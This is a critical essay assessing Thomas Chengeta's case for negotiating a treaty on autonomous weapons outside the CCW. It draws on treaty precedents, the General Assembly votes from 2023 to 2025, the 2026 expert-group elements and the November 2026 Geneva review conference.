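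The argument about scope does not depend on the software being biased. If police use force more often against some groups, those groups will face any new police weapon more often too. But the evidence he cites is mostly about human officers, and someone who favours the weapons could reply that a machine would not share an officer's prejudice or panic. Chengeta would answer that the technology is not neutral, because it reflects the society that builds it. His evidence is stronger on who would face these weapons than on whether the weapons would treat them worse than officers do.

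These people would still have some legal protection under a war-only treaty. Human rights law already forbids discrimination and arbitrary killing, and a CCW protocol would cover Muslim civilians who live in war zones. A government that describes its strikes on terrorists as part of a worldwide armed conflict would also find it awkward to deny that a treaty on armed conflict applied to those strikes. But it could change that description once the treaty was in force. Someone facing a police robot could not use this argument, and would have human rights law but no specific rule requiring human control.

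Chengeta has more direct evidence that the CCW neglects the subject. A draft of the expert group's 2019 report included a paragraph warning that autonomous weapons could worsen racial and gender discrimination. By his account, no state objected to the paragraph during the discussion, but it was missing from the version delegates received that evening. South Africa and Canada asked why, but it was not restored.

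### Treaties made elsewhere

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that applies in both peace and war, and has cited the treaties on chemical weapons, landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons as models. Chengeta correctly replies that none of these came from the CCW. But he is wrong about the origins of some of them, and this affects which alternative to the CCW looks most promising.

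He writes that a General Assembly resolution adopted the Mine Ban Treaty. In fact, states adopted it at a conference in Oslo in September 1997, and the resolution that he cites came after they had signed it. He says the same of the nuclear treaty, where the General Assembly did play a part. It voted in 2016 to convene a conference, and the conference adopted the treaty the following year. Human Rights Watch sets out how states made the three more recent treaties:

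| Treaty | Where states negotiated it | How they adopted it | Parties by late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Stand-alone conferences led by Canada | At a conference in Oslo, without a vote | 164 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Stand-alone conferences led by Norway | At a conference in Dublin, by acclamation | 110 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | A UN conference mandated by the General Assembly | By vote, with one state against and one abstaining | 68 |

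The organisers of the stand-alone conferences could choose who took part. To join the final negotiations on landmines, a state had to sign a declaration committing it to conclude a treaty by the end of 1997, and other states could only observe. All UN members can attend a conference mandated by the General Assembly, including those that oppose its purpose. Both kinds of conference could adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, so no state had a veto.

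Chengeta's mistake makes the General Assembly's record look better than it is. States that made, stored or used the weapons took part in both stand-alone processes. More than half of the countries with stockpiles of cluster munitions joined the talks on banning them, but every nuclear-armed state stayed away from the General Assembly's conference on nuclear weapons. The difference may have more to do with the weapons than with the forum, since governments value nuclear weapons far more than landmines. But if Chengeta wants states that already have autonomous weapons to take part, the stand-alone conferences are the better precedent.

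He could have made more of the Arms Trade Treaty, which his 2021 chapter mentions only in passing. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it at a UN conference in March 2013, and the General Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. This route is much closer to what he hopes will happen with autonomous weapons.

The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention is less helpful to him. He notes that a separate organisation administers it, but states negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that, like the CCW, works by consensus. That forum produced a treaty with wide scope that both the United States and Russia joined. It helped that both governments wanted that treaty, which is not true of one on autonomous weapons.

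### The case for staying in the CCW

Canada told the expert group that the CCW was the right forum because its members include the major military powers. Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom also called it the appropriate or best forum. Chengeta suspects that powerful states like it because of the consensus rule. Human Rights Watch adds that talks elsewhere would be open to every state, though each would have to commit to a common purpose and could no longer block the result. Both replies are reasonable, but a state that takes part to stop a treaty is unlikely to accept those terms.

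Another argument for staying in the CCW is that states could agree on rules for war there and cover policing in a second treaty. Chengeta accepts that they could but says, without much elaboration, that this is "not an ideal situation" because the problems are related and belong in a single treaty.

A better reason for having a single treaty is that the army and the police can buy the same machine. If a state joined only a treaty on war, it could give its police a model that its soldiers are not allowed to use. But if states could agree on rules for war first, waiting for a single treaty would leave soldiers and civilians unprotected in the meantime. Chengeta's preference would be easier to defend if the CCW were not also failing to produce rules for war.

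The most serious objection is that a treaty without the great powers may achieve little. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, said in February 2020 that states could push a treaty through by vote, since most of them do not possess autonomous weapons, but she doubted it would be effective. In his critique of the Canberra principles, Chengeta (2020) answered bluntly that states should not hold back from making the right laws just because the great powers will not join.

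His 2021 chapter gives more practical replies. A treaty creates a standard that campaigners can use to shame governments that have not joined it. His example is the United States, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty but under President Obama adopted a policy against using anti-personnel mines. Chengeta adds that a treaty's rules can eventually become customary law, which binds states that never signed. He also argues that powerful states would not fight so hard against majority decisions if those decisions had no effect.

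The landmine example only partly supports him. He reports in the same chapter that the Trump administration cancelled Obama's policy in January 2020. Public pressure had changed what the United States did, but the next president could undo the change, which would have been harder if the country had joined the treaty.

The argument from customary law is even weaker, because a state that consistently objects while a rule is forming is generally not bound by it. Chengeta concedes that his argument works best where no state objects in this way, but Russia and the United States have already been objecting, though no treaty yet exists.

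The Mine Ban Treaty also had an advantage that a treaty on autonomous weapons might lack. Its members had mines to destroy, and had destroyed more than 55 million by 2022. The countries that joined a treaty on autonomous weapons might have none to give up. They could still promise not to buy any, which would matter as the weapons became cheaper. A treaty might therefore do more to slow the spread of these weapons than to restrain the states already building them.

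### How far he endorses the General Assembly

Chengeta's view of the alternatives became firmer over time, but not steadily. In 2020 he wrote that failure in the CCW would not prevent a treaty, because states had other options, but he did not say which he preferred. At the end of his 2021 chapter, he called a CCW regulation unlikely and hoped that one would emerge instead from "majoritarian institutions like the UN General Assembly".

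Chengeta is more cautious in his 2022 chapter on the CCW. He says that states should "seriously consider" whether the CCW is the right place to negotiate, but he neither tells them to leave nor recommends another forum. He adds that his conclusion does not mean that the CCW is "without merit or advantages". In the Chatham House chapter, he says more bluntly that the CCW cannot address every concern, particularly about racial oppression. There he calls for a new international agreement on non-discrimination, which states could make through the UN or other bodies.

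Only the 2026 article, written with Manyatera, recommends outright that states negotiate under the General Assembly. In it, they advise states not to use forums like the CCW "in their current format and framework". They still treat the meetings of December 2021 as recent, so they may have reached this view well before the article appeared in the Midlands State University Law Review. They do not say whether the General Assembly should adopt a treaty itself or convene a conference to write one.

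## The talks and his argument, 2023 to November 2026

Chengeta had hoped since 2021 that a treaty would come from the General Assembly. Its members voted on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, while the expert group in Geneva worked on its own text.

### Votes in New York

In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Members asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect governments' views and report on them. A year later they voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold informal consultations in New York, which took place in May 2025 and were open to every UN member. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third resolution by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The committee called on the parties to the CCW to finish the text they were working on, with a view to future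 negotiations. The United States voted for the first two resolutions but joined Russia in voting against the third.

Any of these majorities could have convened a treaty conference, as the Assembly did for nuclear weapons in 2016, but members used them to pressure the CCW instead. A government could vote for all three resolutions without wanting a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, or any treaty at all, so the 156 votes are weak evidence of how many states would follow Chengeta's advice.

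### The elements of September 2026

The text stemmed from a new mandate that the CCW's parties gave the expert group in November 2023. Under the mandate, which UNODA's *Final report* (2025) reproduces, the group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that opposed a treaty could work on the wording without conceding that it would become one.

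The group, chaired by Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had never had a three-year mandate before, according to a Dutch government briefing for the New York consultations. The parties had asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but it finished on 4 September 2026. The parties' own annual meeting in 2025 did little to speed up the work. Delegates skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

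In den Bosch presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week. An automatic transcript of that meeting, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records governments' reactions. After 30 days of formal sessions, the group had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which it had failed to do for years. It had also agreed that their use requires "control" and "human judgment", and had settled on measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

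In 2019 the group left out the phrase "meaningful human control" because the United States objected. In 2026 it used "control" alongside "human judgment", the term the United States preferred, but still left out "meaningful".

The agreed text is much weaker than the minimum Chengeta wants. Italy's delegate explained that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". A commander who sets a search area, launches a weapon and then loses contact with it could arguably claim indirect control. Russia's delegate added that each state should decide its own forms and methods of control, which would leave weapons reviewers in about the same position as now.

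Several governments were unhappy with what had been cut. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on exercising control and of any discussion of ethics. France was more satisfied but still wanted work on how to review modified weapons and how to limit a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

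They also disagreed about what to do next. Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama wanted the November conference to open negotiations. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. India wanted more time to deliberate. The United States asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions, "regardless of the words".

### The Seventh Review Conference

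On 22 October, 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate, including Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, France, Germany and Italy. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), relaying Guardian reporting, adds that the International Committee of the Red Cross counted more than 70 states in favour of negotiations. The Ireland-led group planned for 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The United States preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, and Britain did not back the Irish statement.

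The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome, so the commentary is partisan, but the sequence of drafts is specific. A clear majority began the week behind a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed. The text then changed as follows:

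| Stage | What the expert group would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly specifying and codifying existing humanitarian law |
| Friday night | Work on a protocol, then on an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then on one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
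| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version. The second objection is striking because the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". According to delegates, the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations.

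The United States' role in those last hours is less clear. Løvold blames both governments for weakening the text during the week but attributes the final objections to Russia. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) excerpts a Swissinfo report that names the United States among the opponents of a specific negotiating mandate. Swissinfo also reports that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiations.

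The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The expert group now has until 2028 to draft its instrument. The parties have not decided whether it will be legally binding. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), the conference left that to the group's recommendation. Because the CCW works by consensus, Russia or the United States could prevent the group from recommending a treaty, and could object again when the parties considered adopting one.

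### Failure or limited progress

Campaigners treated this as a defeat. Stop Killer Robots spoke of a "watered-down mandate", and Lex International's founder, Beatrice Fihn, spoke of two more years of delay (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

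Officials judged the outcome more favourably. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty, since Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, announced a "significant step forward". Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026), a Swiss news agency report, said more neutrally that the parties had agreed to draw up an international framework, but that a binding accord was out of reach for now.

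The more favorable reading has some merit, because the new mandate is to write the instrument itself, while the old one was to list elements. The verb "elaborate" doesn't rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted one in 2024. Dropping "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was more serious. The first term would have settled the instrument's legal status, and the second would have guaranteed some content. Without them, a voluntary code that restates existing law would satisfy the mandate.

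For someone who wants a treaty, the conference failed. Treaty supporters were in the majority at the start of the week but had only a drafting exercise by the end. Most of the progress since 2023 is in the September text, which would be useful to anyone negotiating a treaty in another forum.

### African freedom ethics

In May 2026, between the expert group's last two sessions, a Zimbabwean law journal published *Examining the jus ad bellum – jus in bello-human rights law dichotomy* (2026), which Chengeta wrote with Gift Manyatera, a former law dean at Midlands State University. Its account of the UN talks stops in December 2021, so it does not respond to anything described above. But it gives the fullest version of Chengeta's view that the CCW is the wrong forum on principle, as well as inefficient.

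Chengeta and Manyatera coin the term "African freedom ethics" for the values of freedom from violence, from discrimination, and from the domination of one people by another. They find these values in Thabo Mbeki's 1996 speech "I am an African" and in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which states that nothing shall justify one people dominating another. They also cite "silencing the guns", the African Union's programme to end wars rather than make them more humane.

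At a colloquium in 2020, a scholar asked one of them which African values were missing from humanitarian law. They concede that its rules have parallels in African custom, but they object to how the law is divided into separate bodies. Humanitarian law does not address whether a war is just, so a state that fears invasion must raise that fear under jus ad bellum, and a state worried about racist policing must raise it under human rights law. Both concerns therefore fall outside the remit of a forum devoted to humanitarian law.

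They then argue that these lines were drawn over time and that Africans had no part in drawing them. Under the medieval doctrine of just war, the reason for fighting mattered most. As European states claimed the freedom to wage war as they chose in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, lawyers turned to regulating how they fought, whatever the cause. The labels jus ad bellum and jus in bello came into use only in the twentieth century. Twelve European states negotiated the first Geneva Convention in 1864, and twenty years later, the authors write, the same powers met in Berlin to partition Africa.

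Some of this is careless. Switzerland hosted the 1864 conference but did not attend the Berlin conference. The authors also write that all African countries were under colonial rule when states negotiated the 1949 Geneva Conventions, but Ethiopia, for one, was independent, and they mention limited African participation in a footnote. Still, the argument depends only on the fact that few Africans had a say in 1864 or 1949.

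A bigger omission is what happened after decolonisation. In the 1970s newly independent states helped to negotiate Additional Protocol I and won a clause, Article 1(4), that treats wars against colonial domination, alien occupation and racist regimes as international armed conflicts. The CCW's scope article refers to that clause. Chengeta and Manyatera quote the reference but remark only that it concerns armed conflict. Former colonies had evidently managed to write into humanitarian law at least one of the values that Chengeta and Manyatera say it lacks.

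Government statements also cast some doubt on their claim that the CCW sidelines the Global South. India was among the strongest opponents of mentioning human rights law in 2021. Chengeta had once urged South Africa to lead the campaign for a ban. In September 2026 it wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks out of the CCW, which its delegate called "the most appropriate and credible framework". That was before the November conference, and South Africa may have changed its position since. But Brazil, Mexico and Panama had also worked towards a CCW protocol. These governments may be wrong about their interests, but it is hard to argue that the CCW excludes their values without explaining why so many of them defended it.

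The authors' argument about membership is stronger, because more than 60 UN members have not joined the CCW and all of them have a vote in the General Assembly.

### Why lawyers keep the lines

The best argument for separating jus ad bellum from jus in bello comes from the history the article recounts. Under the just war doctrine, a side without a just cause counted as criminal and had no rights, so nobody could expect it to observe any rules. Every government says its cause is just, so if a prisoner's treatment depended on whether his country had started the war, each side would have an excuse to mistreat its prisoners. Michael Walzer, the philosopher of just war, therefore calls the two judgements "logically independent", and Chengeta and Manyatera accept that there are good reasons for the division.

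They answer that they are asking a different question, whether states should accept a new weapon at all, and that for this purpose they would put all three bodies of law on an equal footing. This is a fair reply as far as it goes, because a ban that binds aggressor and defender alike does not weaken the protection of prisoners. The reply also shows that Chengeta doesn't need to attack the divisions between these bodies of law to get the treaty he wants. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies in peace and war, and its negotiators did not have to merge any bodies of law to write it.

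The paper also proposes new grounds for declaring a weapon unlawful in itself, including that it makes aggression easier. Heyns had worried about this in 2013, but as a legal test it would be very hard to apply. Cruise missiles and piloted drones also let a government attack without risking soldiers. A small country might want cheap autonomous weapons to hold off a larger one, and if the answer depends on who is using the weapon against whom, the test brings back the question of whether the war is just. Few governments' reviewers would report that their own new weapon made aggression easier.

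Racial discrimination, the other main ground they propose, would work better. A reviewer could test whether a targeting system misidentifies people of one skin colour more often than those of another, and reject it if it does. This test would catch biased software, but not an accurate system that a government uses mainly against one group. The authors would cover such uses with a separate "Principle Against Discrimination and Oppression", which would apply to the development and use of military AI and to policy on it.

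Their last recommendation is a binding treaty that would prohibit using autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. As worded, this is narrower than the Campaign's model, which would also ban developing and producing them.

### What a vote elsewhere would change

The November conference bears out Chengeta's criticism of the consensus rule almost exactly. Nearly 100 of the 128 parties wanted negotiations, but early on Saturday they gave up the word "negotiate" because Russia would not accept it. The conference lends less support to his explanation for the deadlock, at least the part about contested values. Ethics had dropped out of the text by September, as Panama complained, but that did not end the deadlock. Russia objected to negotiating prohibitions of any kind, which looks much more like protecting its weapons programme than disagreeing about values.

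Chengeta was also right that the talks were slow, but their pace was mostly a symptom of political disagreement. The group met for ten days a year and could have met for longer. More days would have helped with the technical questions France raised, but would not have changed the Russian delegation's instructions.

The record supports Chengeta on scope. The September elements tie human control to the law applicable in armed conflict, and Friday's "framework protocol" would have specified and codified humanitarian law. Even if Russia had accepted that draft, the resulting protocol would not have covered police use of the same weapons.

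In September, Panama had mentioned another route, Article 8 of the CCW. It lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, to which all states are invited. That would overcome a refusal to start talks. But states must adopt any new protocol in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so a determined opponent could probably still block its adoption.

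A conference convened by the General Assembly could adopt a treaty by vote. Under that rule, no single state could have struck out "prohibitions and restrictions" at 3:30 in the morning. The organisers could also set a scope that included policing, if they had the votes. India would still object to human rights language in New York, but it would have only one vote. Supporters of a treaty would also have less reason to make concessions like those they made in Geneva, where they weakened their own text several times in one night and still did not get a mandate to negotiate.

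The vote could not bind the states that lost it. Russia and the United States would be free to stay out of a new treaty, and their forces would remain subject only to existing law, as each interprets it. Both governments accepted the September elements, but these are undemanding and not binding. Some supporters might also hesitate to leave the CCW. Japan, South Korea and Italy all said in September that the work belonged there, and South Korea stressed the need to keep the major states involved. None of the resolutions has required such governments to decide whether they would join a conference without the United States.
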